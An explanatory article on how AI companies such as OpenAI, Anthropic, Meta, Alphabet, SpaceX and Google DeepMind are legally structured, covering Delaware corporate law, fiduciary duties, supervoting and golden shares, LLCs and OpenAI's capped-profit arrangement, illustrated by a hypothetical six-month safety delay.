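# Corporate structures of AI companies: who controls them, whom they must serve, and who can enforce it

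## Ownership, control and duty in a company

The corporate structure of an AI company is the arrangement of legal entities, shares and contracts that determines who runs the company, whose interests those people must serve and where the profits go. Many AI developers are ordinary corporations or units of one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have more unusual structures. Between them, they have used limited partnerships, caps on investors' profits, public benefit corporations, a nonprofit parent and a trust, partly to give people other than investors a say in how the companies develop and release AI. How much say those people actually have depends on general company law, mostly that of Delaware, the US state where both companies incorporated.

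### The company as a legal person

A corporation is a legal entity that can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, anyone can create one, whether or not they live in the state, by filing a certificate of incorporation, the public founding document that binds the company's directors and stockholders. (Lawyers often call this document a "charter". The OpenAI Charter is a separate statement of principles.) The corporation exists from the moment of filing and normally continues until someone dissolves it, even when its shares change owners.

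Because the company is a separate legal person, its stockholders are not, by default, liable for its debts. Suppose an investor pays $1 million for shares, and the company later owes $50 million in damages but has only $10 million. The creditors can take the $10 million, and the investor's shares become worthless, but the creditors cannot take the investor's house. The company's certificate of incorporation can make stockholders liable for more, and stockholders are always liable for their own wrongdoing.

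### Stockholders, directors and officers

Stockholders own shares in the company, but they do not own its computers or models, and they do not manage it. Under the Delaware Code, a board of directors manages the business or directs those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The stockholders' main power is to elect that board, normally once a year, with one vote per share. Under the default rules, each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, so a holder of 51% of the votes can fill every seat and leave a holder of the other 49% with none.

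The board in turn usually appoints the officers, such as the chief executive, who run the company from day to day. Stockholders elect the directors but cannot easily appoint officers themselves. *Chancery invalidates attempt of majority stockholder to appoint officers* (2015) describes a case in which a holder of most of the votes tried to do so, and the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, refused to allow it. A majority holder who wants a new chief executive has to elect directors who will appoint one.

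The board can dismiss officers, but only the stockholders can remove directors, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director at any time and for any reason. The main exception is a staggered board, which divides the directors into as many as three groups and puts one group up for election each year. Stockholders can then remove a director early only for cause, unless the certificate allows removal without cause. With three equal groups, even a holder of most of the votes needs two annual meetings to replace a majority of the board.

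### Fiduciary duty and the business judgment rule

Directors and officers make decisions with other people's money, so they owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. In an ordinary Delaware company, they owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's official guide for the public. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to use their position for personal gain or to have the company break the law for profit. It also requires them to make a good-faith effort to monitor whether managers comply with regulations. The duty of care requires them to review the material information before a decision and to read what management supplies critically. This standard is lenient, since courts generally intervene only for gross negligence.

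Under the business judgment rule, courts also do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest, even if the decisions turn out badly. The best-known example is a suit over the severance package of Michael Ovitz, a former president of Disney. Cadwalader's *The Disney Decision* (2005) recounts how the Court of Chancery, after a 37-day trial, found for the directors on every count, although it thought the board had fallen well short of good practice. A grossly careless director may still pay nothing, because the certificate can remove directors' personal liability for money damages for breaches of care, though not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law.

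The business judgment rule protects directors much less when they have a personal stake in the outcome. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court described a spectrum of standards, with the business judgment rule the most lenient and "entire fairness" the strictest. Under entire fairness, the defendants must normally prove that both the price and the process were fair to the company and its stockholders. The choice of standard can strongly affect a lawsuit, because entire-fairness claims often survive early attempts to dismiss them, and the defendants then face the cost and risk of a trial.

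### Splitting the votes from the money

The shares described so far each carry one vote and an equal claim on the money, but a corporation may also issue classes of stock with different rights. Voting rights (a say on directors and major decisions) and economic rights (a share of profits or sale proceeds) can therefore go to different people. Under the Delaware Code, a class can have full, limited or no voting rights, and the certificate of incorporation sets its claim on dividends and other payouts.

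For a concrete case, take a company with 10 million shares. The founders hold 1 million Class A shares with ten votes each, and outside investors hold 9 million Class B shares with one vote each. Every share has the same economic rights. If somebody buys the company for $1 billion, the split looks like this:

| Holder | Shares | Votes per share | Portion of all votes | Sale proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
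| Founders | 1 million | 10 | 52.6% | $100 million |
| Investors | 9 million | 1 | 47.4% | $900 million |

The founders can elect the whole board with a tenth of the economic rights. If any shares they sell turn into one-vote shares, they keep their majority until their stake falls to one eleventh of the company, about 9.1%. Non-voting stock removes that minimum. If the company raises money by issuing 90 million non-voting shares, the founders own 1% of the economic rights but still have 52.6% of the votes. The Delaware Court of Chancery made the general point in *Colon v. Bumble, Inc.* (2023) that insiders who add a non-voting class can keep control at any level of economic ownership.

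If the company issues one more share, a Class C share with no claim on any money but with the right to elect three of the five directors, the founders' 52.6% decides only the other two seats. A share with control rights and no economic rights is usually called a "golden share", the term used in *Moelis and Its Aftermath*, a commentary on Delaware law. Only the holder of Class C can remove the three Class C directors without cause, and the Delaware Code gives a class its own vote on any change to the certificate that would harm its special rights, so the founders and investors together could not simply vote the golden share away. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works through a share built on this principle.

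### Parents and subsidiaries

Under the Delaware Code, a corporation may own and vote shares in other companies. A company that controls another through its shares is the parent, and the company it controls is the subsidiary. The two remain separate legal persons, so the parent normally risks only what it has invested. Like any other stockholder, the parent exerts control by electing directors, who know it can remove them. It cannot be a director itself, because every director must be a human being.

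Conflicts arise when the subsidiary has other stockholders too. In the Clearway case, Clearway Energy Group LLC was the majority stockholder of Clearway Energy, Inc., which also had public stockholders. One of them, Thomas Drew Rutledge, alleged that the subsidiary had overpaid its parent for an asset related to an Idaho wind project, in a deal that closed at $117 million. The Delaware Supreme Court explained that any stockholder may vote in its own interest, but a controlling stockholder that uses its control over the company's decisions owes a duty of loyalty to the company and its minority stockholders.

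That duty has become easier to satisfy. Until March 2025, a parent that wanted the protection of the business judgment rule for a deal with its subsidiary needed approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the minority stockholders. A statute, Senate Bill 21, then made either approval sufficient for most deals, though buying out the minority altogether still requires both. Rutledge challenged the statute, and the court upheld it in February 2026.

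The same statute defined a controlling stockholder without reference to economic rights. A stockholder qualifies by holding a majority of the votes, by having the right to choose a majority of the board, or by having at least a third of the votes together with managerial power that amounts to majority control. On that wording, the holder of the golden share above would be a controlling stockholder despite having no economic rights.

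### Statute, certificate and private agreement

The rules for a particular company come in three layers. At the top is the statute, which consists largely of defaults. One vote per share applies unless the certificate provides otherwise, and even management by the board gives way to a certificate that puts somebody else in charge. Reading the statute alone therefore reveals rather little about who controls a given company. The certificate of incorporation is the second layer, and most of the unusual arrangements at AI companies need a place in it. (Bylaws, the internal rules on meetings, officers and the like, sit just below the certificate and cannot contradict it.)

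Private agreements form the third layer. A company can promise a stockholder by contract not to take certain actions without that stockholder's consent. It was unclear how far such promises could restrict a board until 2024, when the Court of Chancery ruled against an agreement of this type at the investment bank Moelis. The court observed that Moelis could have achieved most of what it wanted through the certificate or a golden share. Less than a month later, as *Moelis and Its Aftermath* recounts, a bill to permit such contracts was before the legislature, and the governor signed it that July. Under the resulting provision of the Delaware Code, a company can give stockholders veto rights by contract, but nobody can enforce a term against the company if it conflicts with the certificate. Outsiders can obtain the certificate from the state but may not be able to see a private agreement.

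### Choosing a state

A company can incorporate in a state where it has no office or staff. That state's law then governs relations among its stockholders, directors and officers, wherever the company operates. But laws on privacy, employment or product safety apply wherever it does business, so an AI lab in San Francisco must follow California's even if it is incorporated elsewhere.

Delaware has long been the usual choice. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 have their legal home there, among some 2.28 million entities, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. Its experienced judges and quick handling of disputes attract companies, as the Daily Journal's *Delaware Fights to Keep its Corporate Crown Amid the Rising 'DExit' Trend* (2026) notes, and its large body of past cases helps lawyers predict results. Some companies have recently moved to Texas or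 Nevada, complaining that Delaware's courts had become unpredictable, but the numbers are small so far. Mondaq's *Reincorporation Considerations* counts about 60 US public companies that changed their state or country of incorporation since the start of 2024. Roughly half of them left Delaware, and about 30% moved to it.

The choice can greatly affect enforcement. Texas lets a company set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of its shares, that stockholders must own before they can sue on its behalf. A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) describes the first real test of that law. A Southwest Airlines stockholder with 100 shares challenged the end of the airline's free-baggage policy, and a federal court dismissed the case. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, is a Texas corporation and has adopted the 3% threshold. At a company worth $500 billion, 3% is $15 billion of stock, which rules out nearly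 everyone except founders and the largest funds.

### Four questions and a test case

Any form that an AI company takes can be examined with the same four questions:

1. Who picks the people in charge, and who can remove them?
2. Whom must those people serve?
3. Who gets the money?
4. Who can go to court if the people in charge neglect their duty?

These questions can have different answers within one company. In the company with the golden share, the holder of that share picks most of the board, but the board owes its duty to the corporation and all its stockholders. The investors collect most of the money. Any stockholder might be able to sue, including those who cannot elect a director. A structure can look strong on the first question but be weak on the fourth, because directors are left to police themselves if nobody can enforce their duty.

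These questions are easier to understand when applied to a specific decision. Suppose a lab has a new model ready for release and customers waiting to pay for it. The lab's safety staff have seen behaviour in testing that they cannot explain, and they ask for a six-month delay. Management expects that the lab would lose $3 billion in revenue and perhaps its lead over a competitor. No regulation requires or forbids the delay, and no director has a personal stake in the outcome.

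Three powers matter here: ordering the delay over everyone else's objections, blocking it, and punishing the people who chose it, by removing them or taking them to court. The safety staff have none of these powers by default. They report, directly or through others, to the officers, who can turn the request down unless the company's own documents provide otherwise.

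## The ordinary corporation and the corporate subsidiary

Most AI developers are ordinary stock corporations, or companies wholly owned by one, with no trust, nonprofit parent or stated public benefit. If the safety staff of such a company ask for a six-month delay that would cost $3 billion in revenue, the directors have to decide on behalf of the stockholders, who would bear the loss. Delaware's courts have come close to stating a rule that directors must maximise profit, but they enforce it much less strictly than people often suggest when they say the law leaves directors no choice.

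### Must directors maximise profit?

The best-known statement of the duty comes from a fight over craigslist, the classified-ads website. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who together held about 72% of the stock, charged for a few kinds of listing, kept the rest free and had no wish to earn more. eBay owned the other 28.4% and had launched a competing site. In January 2008 the two men, acting as directors, took three steps against eBay:

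- They staggered the board, so that eBay could no longer be sure of electing a director.
- They issued themselves new shares, on terms that eBay declined, which cut eBay's stake to 24.9%.
- They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that lets a board heavily dilute anyone who buys more than a set amount of stock. They said they wanted to stop eBay from buying control from their heirs.

In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the staggered board and cancelled the other two measures. Newmark and Buckmaster had defended the pill as protection for craigslist's public-service culture. The court answered that they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken millions of dollars from eBay, so they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." According to *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark*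 (2017), many commentators took this as a decisive ruling that a for-profit corporation may lawfully pursue only stockholder wealth.

The decision itself is narrower. The court did not order craigslist to charge for its free listings, and it observed that the two men could keep their approach for as long as they held the majority. It also had other grounds for cancelling the pill, finding that the two men had adopted it to punish eBay for competing and that it was a poor way to protect craigslist's culture in any case. The opinion is permissive about everyday decisions because, under the business judgment rule, the court will not question a rational judgment that higher pay, a charitable gift or a particular corporate culture ultimately benefits stockholders.

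Directors therefore have to aim at value for stockholders, but they have a lot of freedom in how and when they pursue it. A board that delays a model can reason that a serious failure would bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Suppose the directors think such a failure would cost the company $60 billion. A delay that costs $3 billion is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by more than five percentage points. The business judgment rule protects the directors even if these estimates are wrong.

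This reasoning is harder to apply when most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion and the delay would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, more than three times the cost of waiting. But because of limited liability, the stockholders can lose at most their $100 billion, so their expected loss is only $1 billion. The delay would therefore benefit the public but cost the stockholders more than it saves them. A board could probably still find a business reason to wait. But if it wrote down these figures and said it was waiting purely for the public's sake, it would be in roughly the position of the craigslist directors.

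In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Court of Chancery held that a company's directors owe their duty to stockholders as investors in that company, not as owners of diversified portfolios. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, had made a version of the argument that many stockholders own a slice of the whole economy through index funds, so damage to outsiders hurts them too. The court rejected it.

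The business judgment rule also protects directors who listen to the safety staff and then release the model on schedule. Unless the release breaks the law, a stockholder who wanted the delay has no better case than one who opposed it.

### When the company is for sale

Directors lose much of this freedom when they sell control of the company. The Delaware Supreme Court set this rule in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986). The board of Revlon, a cosmetics maker, was resisting a takeover by Pantry Pride, a supermarket company, and agreed to sell to the investment firm Forstmann Little for $57.25 a share instead. Forstmann had promised to support the price of Revlon's notes, whose holders were threatening to sue the directors. Pantry Pride then offered $58. The court held that once the sale had become inevitable, the directors had to get the best price for stockholders and could not favour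 the noteholders at the stockholders' expense.

An AI lab might receive two bids, one of $100 billion in cash from a bidder that promises to keep the lab's safety team and release policy, and one of $105 billion from a bidder that plans to scrap both. Under the rule, if the bids are equally likely to close, the directors generally cannot take the lower one for the sake of safety. They could take it if the higher bidder's financing looked shaky or a regulator seemed likely to block its deal, since those risks affect what stockholders receive.

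Under *Revlon*, a board that decides to sell the company for cash cannot choose the buyer on grounds of caution, even if the business judgment rule allowed it to run a cautious lab for years. *Revlon* does not require a sale, so a board that wants to protect a safety policy can usually keep the company independent. The rule also generally does not apply when two companies with widely scattered stockholders merge by exchanging shares, because no new controller takes over.

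### Founders with supervoting shares

Newmark and Buckmaster needed most of craigslist's stock to run the company as they liked. Founders with supervoting shares, which carry extra votes, can do the same with far less stock. Meta, which develops its AI models within the main company, has about 2.2 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten votes each, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Class B is therefore 13.5% of the stock but carries 60.9% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, holds nearly all the Class B shares.

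Other stockholders can submit proposals, but these cannot pass against Zuckerberg's votes. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, published a filing about a 2025 proposal concerning hate on Meta's platforms. By the filer's count, the proposal won more than 46% of the votes cast by stockholders other than Zuckerberg, and it failed. Even a proposal to phase out the extra votes needs his support. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces one that asks the board to do so within seven years or another period that the board can justify.

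The other stockholders do pay for the founder's choices. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, after years of resisting activists who had raised such issues at its annual meetings. (Anthropic's founders are arranging their own control through a single special share.)

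Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes of stock, with one vote, ten votes and no votes per share. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the ten-vote class. Together they have slightly over half of the votes, according to the company's recent annual reports. Each has roughly a quarter, so neither has a majority alone. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answers to a board that the two founders can replace if they agree.

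SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026, gives its founder the most control of the three. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Elon Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 82%. His Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, also elect a majority of the board as a separate class, so he could choose most of the directors as long as he held most of the Class B votes, even if his share of the total vote fell below half. His economic stake is much smaller. Fund overseers put it at 42% in a letter reported by Fortune (2026) and objected that the other stockholders would carry most of the economic risk.

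Musk also has protection that ordinary supervoting founders lack. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and he controls that vote. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, who called the provision uncommon. The provision would matter in an emergency because it prevents SpaceX's directors from dismissing Musk. Meta's directors could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg, and he would then need to replace them to get his job back.

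Whether founder control is good for safety depends almost entirely on the founder. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore investors who want a faster release and block a hostile takeover, but the same votes protect a founder who ignores the safety staff. Founders can also change course without asking anyone, and the craigslist case suggests it is hard for them to bind whoever holds their shares next.

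### The wholly owned subsidiary

A wholly owned subsidiary has one stockholder, its parent, so it has no minority stockholders like those who could sue over the Clearway deal. In *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's stockholders. If the parent wants the subsidiary to give up a profitable product for the good of the group, the subsidiary's directors can normally comply, provided it can still pay its debts.

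Google DeepMind, the lab behind Google's Gemini models, grew out of DeepMind, a small London lab that Google bought in 2014. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years for more independence. One idea was to adopt a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because the founders believed that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in the spring of 2021. Two years later, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind.

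DeepMind had little legal leverage in these talks. It was an English company, so English law required its directors to promote its success for the benefit of its stockholders, while having regard to employees, the community and the environment. But its only stockholder was part of the Google group, which could remove the directors and rewrite the company's constitution. Even a generous settlement might not have lasted if Google had kept all the shares and the power to amend the terms. For DeepMind's independence to last, Google would have had to give some of its powers to an outsider, for example through a golden share. The founders' main leverage was that they and their researchers could leave.

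Owning a company through a subsidiary can also protect the parent, as SpaceX's purchase of xAI shows. xAI, Musk's AI company, makes the Grok chatbot and owns the social network X. It had given up its status as a benefit corporation before SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) describes a "triangular merger", in which the buyer sets up a new company that merges with the target in the buyer's place. The target's stockholders receive shares in the buyer, here 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, and the target's business ends up in a subsidiary.

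This arrangement kept xAI's debts, contracts and legal liabilities separate from SpaceX. xAI had inherited $12 billion of debt from X and had since taken on at least $5 billion more, and the structure kept the purchase from triggering early repayment. European authorities were also investigating X over sexualised deepfakes that Grok had allegedly spread. Anyone who won damages from X could not normally claim SpaceX's rockets or satellites. This limit on liability weakens the business case for caution, because a parent that can lose only the subsidiary has less reason to pay for a delay.

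Musk controlled both companies, so he had a conflict of interest over the price, which Delaware courts examine closely. A higher value for xAI gave its investors a larger share of SpaceX at the expense of SpaceX's other stockholders. The D&O Diary (2026), a publication on directors' liability, points out that because both companies were still private, Musk could set their relative values and close the deal without the disclosure and delay of a public-company merger. The deal also used two new companies in Nevada, where directors are generally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of law.

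The separation between xAI and SpaceX may not have lasted. In May 2026, Musk announced that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and that its products would come from SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that xAI took that name in July. Changing its name did not by itself end xAI as a legal entity. If that entity still exists, its liabilities remain its own, but if it has been merged into SpaceX, SpaceX has taken them on.

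### Mistral, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence

Mistral, the French developer, is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a simplified joint-stock company. French law requires this type of company to have a president and leaves most other questions of control to its articles, so founders and investors can divide power much as they like. The French Civil Code requires every company to consider the social and environmental effects of its business. This requirement is broader than Delaware's, but it gives neither the public nor a safety team a vote.

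DeepSeek is a Chinese limited liability company that grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled about 84% of the company, partly through other entities, according to Chinese company records that Reuters reported in early 2025. This gave Liang control similar to Musk's without a special class of shares.

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a for-profit US company. At its launch, the founders promised to insulate its safety work from short-term commercial pressure and said they would release no product before a safe superintelligence. They did not announce a trust or nonprofit parent to enforce these commitments. In an ordinary corporation, such commitments are a business plan that the board can change. Investors' power to push for a change depends on voting rights and private agreements that the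 company has not published.

### Who can order the six-month delay

If the lab is an ordinary corporation with no controlling stockholder, its chief executive or board can order the delay. The business judgment rule will almost certainly protect them if they have looked at the safety staff's evidence. Investors who object can vote the directors out at the next annual meeting, or over two meetings if the board is staggered. The delay would be over before many of those votes took place, but directors who expect a vote may well decide not to delay.

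A founder who has voting control and is also the chief executive can order the delay or forbid it. The board can overrule the founder, but the founder can then replace the board. Outside investors can do little except sell their shares. A court would probably not intervene either way, since nobody in the test case has a personal stake in the outcome. But if the founder owned a competing lab that stood to gain from the delay, a Delaware court might require the founder to prove that the decision was fair to the company.

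In a wholly owned subsidiary, the lab's chief executive can ask for the delay, and perhaps start it, but the parent can reverse the decision the same day. At Google DeepMind, that power belongs to Alphabet's management, then its board, and finally Page and Brin if they vote together. The lab's directors could refuse the parent's instruction, but the parent could replace them with directors who would follow it.

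## Partnerships, LLCs and capped profit

A corporation comes with a board, voting stockholders and directors' duties unless its founders arrange otherwise. A limited partnership or a limited liability company (LLC) leaves most of these matters to a private contract. The contract can set who runs the business, whether that person owes investors any loyalty, and the most each investor can earn. From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI used both forms to keep a nonprofit in charge of a business that needed billions of dollars from investors.

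### General partners and limited partners

A limited partnership has at least one general partner, who runs the business, and at least one limited partner, who supplies money and has little say. The general partner is liable for all the partnership's debts. Limited partners can normally lose only what they put in. However, a limited partner who helps run the business can become liable to outsiders who mistook that person for a general partner.

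Suppose ten investors put $10 million each into a partnership that then loses a lawsuit and owes $300 million. The creditors can take the $100 million and pursue the general partner for the other $200 million. The general partner is therefore usually an LLC with few assets of its own, so that the people behind it are not liable either.

Limited partners do not elect the general partner each year the way stockholders elect directors. They can remove it only if the partnership agreement gives them that power.

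### Members and managers

The owners of an LLC are its members, and none of them is liable for its debts by default. The members run the company themselves, with those who hold more than half of the profit shares deciding, unless their operating agreement appoints a manager. The manager can be another company, so a parent can run an LLC directly instead of electing people to a board. (Anthropic's founders also chose an LLC to hold their special share.)

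The Delaware Code's *Certificate of formation* requires the founders of an LLC to file only its name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of an agent who can receive legal papers. The operating agreement, which sets out who runs the company and who gets the profits, stays private.

### Who pays the tax

An ordinary corporation pays tax on its profits, and its stockholders usually pay tax again on their dividends. A partnership normally pays no income tax, but each partner pays tax on a share of the profit, even if the partnership has kept the money. An LLC with several members is taxed like a partnership by default. It can choose to be taxed as a corporation, which does not change who runs it.

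That election is useful to a charity. If a charity is a partner in a business unrelated to its charitable purpose, it may owe tax on its share of the income, and too much such income can endanger its tax exemption. An LLC that has elected corporate treatment pays the tax itself, so the income does not count as the charity's own. Tax lawyers call such a company a "blocker".

### Removing fiduciary duties

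By default, the people who run a Delaware limited partnership or LLC owe much the same fiduciary duties as corporate directors, but the parties can agree otherwise. Section 18-1101 of the Delaware Code allows an LLC agreement to expand, restrict or eliminate a manager's duties, including fiduciary duties. Section 17-1101 gives limited partnerships the same freedom in nearly identical words. A corporation's certificate of incorporation cannot change directors' duties to the same extent.

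Neither kind of agreement can eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a promise that courts read into every contract. The covenant is much weaker than a fiduciary duty. A fiduciary has to treat the company and its members fairly, while a party to a contract only has to act in good faith towards the contract's terms and purpose, as the law firm Morris James (2025) explains. According to Morris James (2018), courts use the covenant only to fill gaps in an agreement, based on what the parties could reasonably expect from its written terms.

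For example, suppose an agreement allows the manager to reinvest all profits. An investor who has waited ten years for a payout cannot use the covenant to demand one, because the agreement already covers reinvestment. But suppose the agreement promises investors a payout if the manager sells the business, and the manager avoids a "sale" by leasing every asset to a friendly company for 99 years. A court might well find a gap in the agreement and fill it in the investors' favour.

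Courts have allowed some claims under the implied covenant and rejected others. Morris James' *Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing Saves Employee's Claim* recounts *Smith v. Scott* (2021), in which an employee's claim over an improper termination survived under the covenant even though the parties had opted out of fiduciary duties. In *Khan v. Warburg Pincus* (2025), the Court of Chancery rejected what it saw as a disguised fiduciary claim. Limited partners are in the same position as LLC members. Mondaq cites *Brinckerhoff v. Enbridge* (2017), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that limited partners cannot rely on fiduciary principles once their agreement has validly removed those principles.

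### How OpenAI combined the forms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., now called the OpenAI Foundation. By 2018, its board had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power and staff it needed, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that could sell stakes to investors and employed about 100 people, most of OpenAI's staff (OpenAI, 2019).

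Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, traced how the nonprofit kept control after Microsoft had become a major investor:

1. The nonprofit owned and controlled a small company called OpenAI GP LLC.
2. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner of OpenAI LP, in which outside investors and employees held stakes.
3. OpenAI LP was the majority owner of another company, OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft held 49%. OpenAI GP LLC was the manager of this company too.

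The nonprofit therefore ran both businesses without needing most of the economic rights in either. Aprill and colleagues inferred from the nonprofit's tax filings that its interest was 50% or less. The lower company had elected to be taxed as a corporation and served as a blocker, which protected the nonprofit's tax exemption. But the company was still an LLC under Delaware law, so it could have a manager that the nonprofit controlled.

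OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors might conflict with the mission, including every decision about payouts to investors and employees. In March 2019, three of the eight directors were employees.

The LLCs have outlasted this arrangement. OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, but OpenAI OpCo, LLC still named OpenAI Global, LLC as its member in OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California campaign-finance filing.

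### What investors and employees agreed to

OpenAI's paperwork for investors and employees began with a notice, in a large purple box, that the general partner's duty to the mission and the principles of the OpenAI Charter took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The notice also warned that OpenAI might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash without owing investors anything. The operating agreement of OpenAI Global also advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

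Under these terms, the nonprofit's board could have ordered the six-month delay in the test case through OpenAI GP LLC and given public safety as the only reason. The craigslist directors got into trouble for openly putting something else ahead of stockholder value, but OpenAI's investors had agreed in writing to come second. An investor who sued over the lost $3 billion would have had a very weak case, and the implied covenant would probably not have helped, because the agreement covered the point expressly. Investors did not elect the nonprofit's board, so they could not vote it out. They could still refuse to put in more money, and employees could threaten to leave.

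The contract was much less useful to outsiders who wanted a delay that the board refused. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI had created the duty to the mission in the LLC's operating agreement. Generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and few investors would sue to make a company earn less. Contractual protections are also easier to change out of public view. OpenAI said in 2019 that it might update the arrangement "as the world changes".

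One of the group's private agreements is now public. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed a company in which employees held interests, and it gave them very little power:

- Members could not sell or leave without the company's consent.
- The manager, OpenAI GP LLC, decided whether members could take part in an organised sale, how much they could sell and at what price.
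- Members who left had 60 days to sign a general release of legal claims against the company, or they would lose all their units, including those they had already earned.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the agreement for the manager. He also signed for the members, because OpenAI GP LLC held their power of attorney.

The release mattered for safety as well as pay, because an employee who resigned over an unsafe model had to choose between keeping the units and the right to sue. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled vested units and would not do so.

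### How the cap worked

OpenAI called its new form a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI LP negotiated a cap on returns with each limited partner in advance, as a multiple of the money invested. For the first round of investors, which included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, the cap was 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

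The cap applied to the total an investor received over the life of the investment, not to each year's profit. Suppose the $10 million bought a right to 1% of all payouts:

| Total payouts by the business | 1% share | Investor receives | Excess to the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $400 million | $400 million | $0 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

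Until payouts reached $100 billion, the investor would be in the same position as an uncapped one, and would have the same reasons to want a fast release unless it expected to reach the cap. Selling the stake would not normally have avoided the cap. Under the Aestas agreement, for example, a buyer generally took over the economic terms of the seller's stake.

OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to any returns above the caps. In 2019 it also received a capped stake of its own in exchange for assets it transferred to the partnership. OpenAI based the size of that stake on an independent valuation.

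### Lower caps, rising caps and Microsoft's terms

OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors as the risk fell, but it did not publish them. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft was not part of the first round, but it would not disclose Microsoft's cap. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, later testified that the capped-profit structure was "surprising and interesting" and unlike anything he had seen.

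The best figures come from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's turn towards profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the target and describes planning documents from early 2023. A memo to Microsoft's board listed this sum as the "target redemption amount", according to California Insider. The term suggests that OpenAI could retire Microsoft's stake after paying that amount, which would cap Microsoft's return at about seven times its investment.

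But that cap was to rise with inflation, and by another 20% a year from 2025, until Microsoft had received the full amount. Even without inflation, $92 billion would become $191 billion after four increases and about $570 billion after ten. The first investors' caps were reportedly also going to rise by 20% a year, which would have taken them from 100 times their investment to more than 600 times after a decade.

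A fixed cap of 100 times their investment limits how much money investors can ever take out, while a cap that grows by 20% a year mainly limits their annual rate of return. With the growing cap, the nonprofit gets an excess only if the business outgrows the cap. If the business grew by 15% a year and paid nothing out, the nonprofit's prospects would get worse every year. The rising cap also partly compensated investors for waiting, which may have made a delay easier for them to accept.

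*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) repeats press reports that Microsoft could take up to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment. On those terms, OpenAI would have needed at least $17.3 billion of profit to repay Microsoft's $13 billion.

OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, so Microsoft's return on its stake is no longer limited. Its 27% of the new corporation was then worth about $135 billion, according to the Miami Herald, more than the $92 billion target. GeekWire cited a later report that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft are capped at $38 billion, but that limit is part of a separate commercial agreement.

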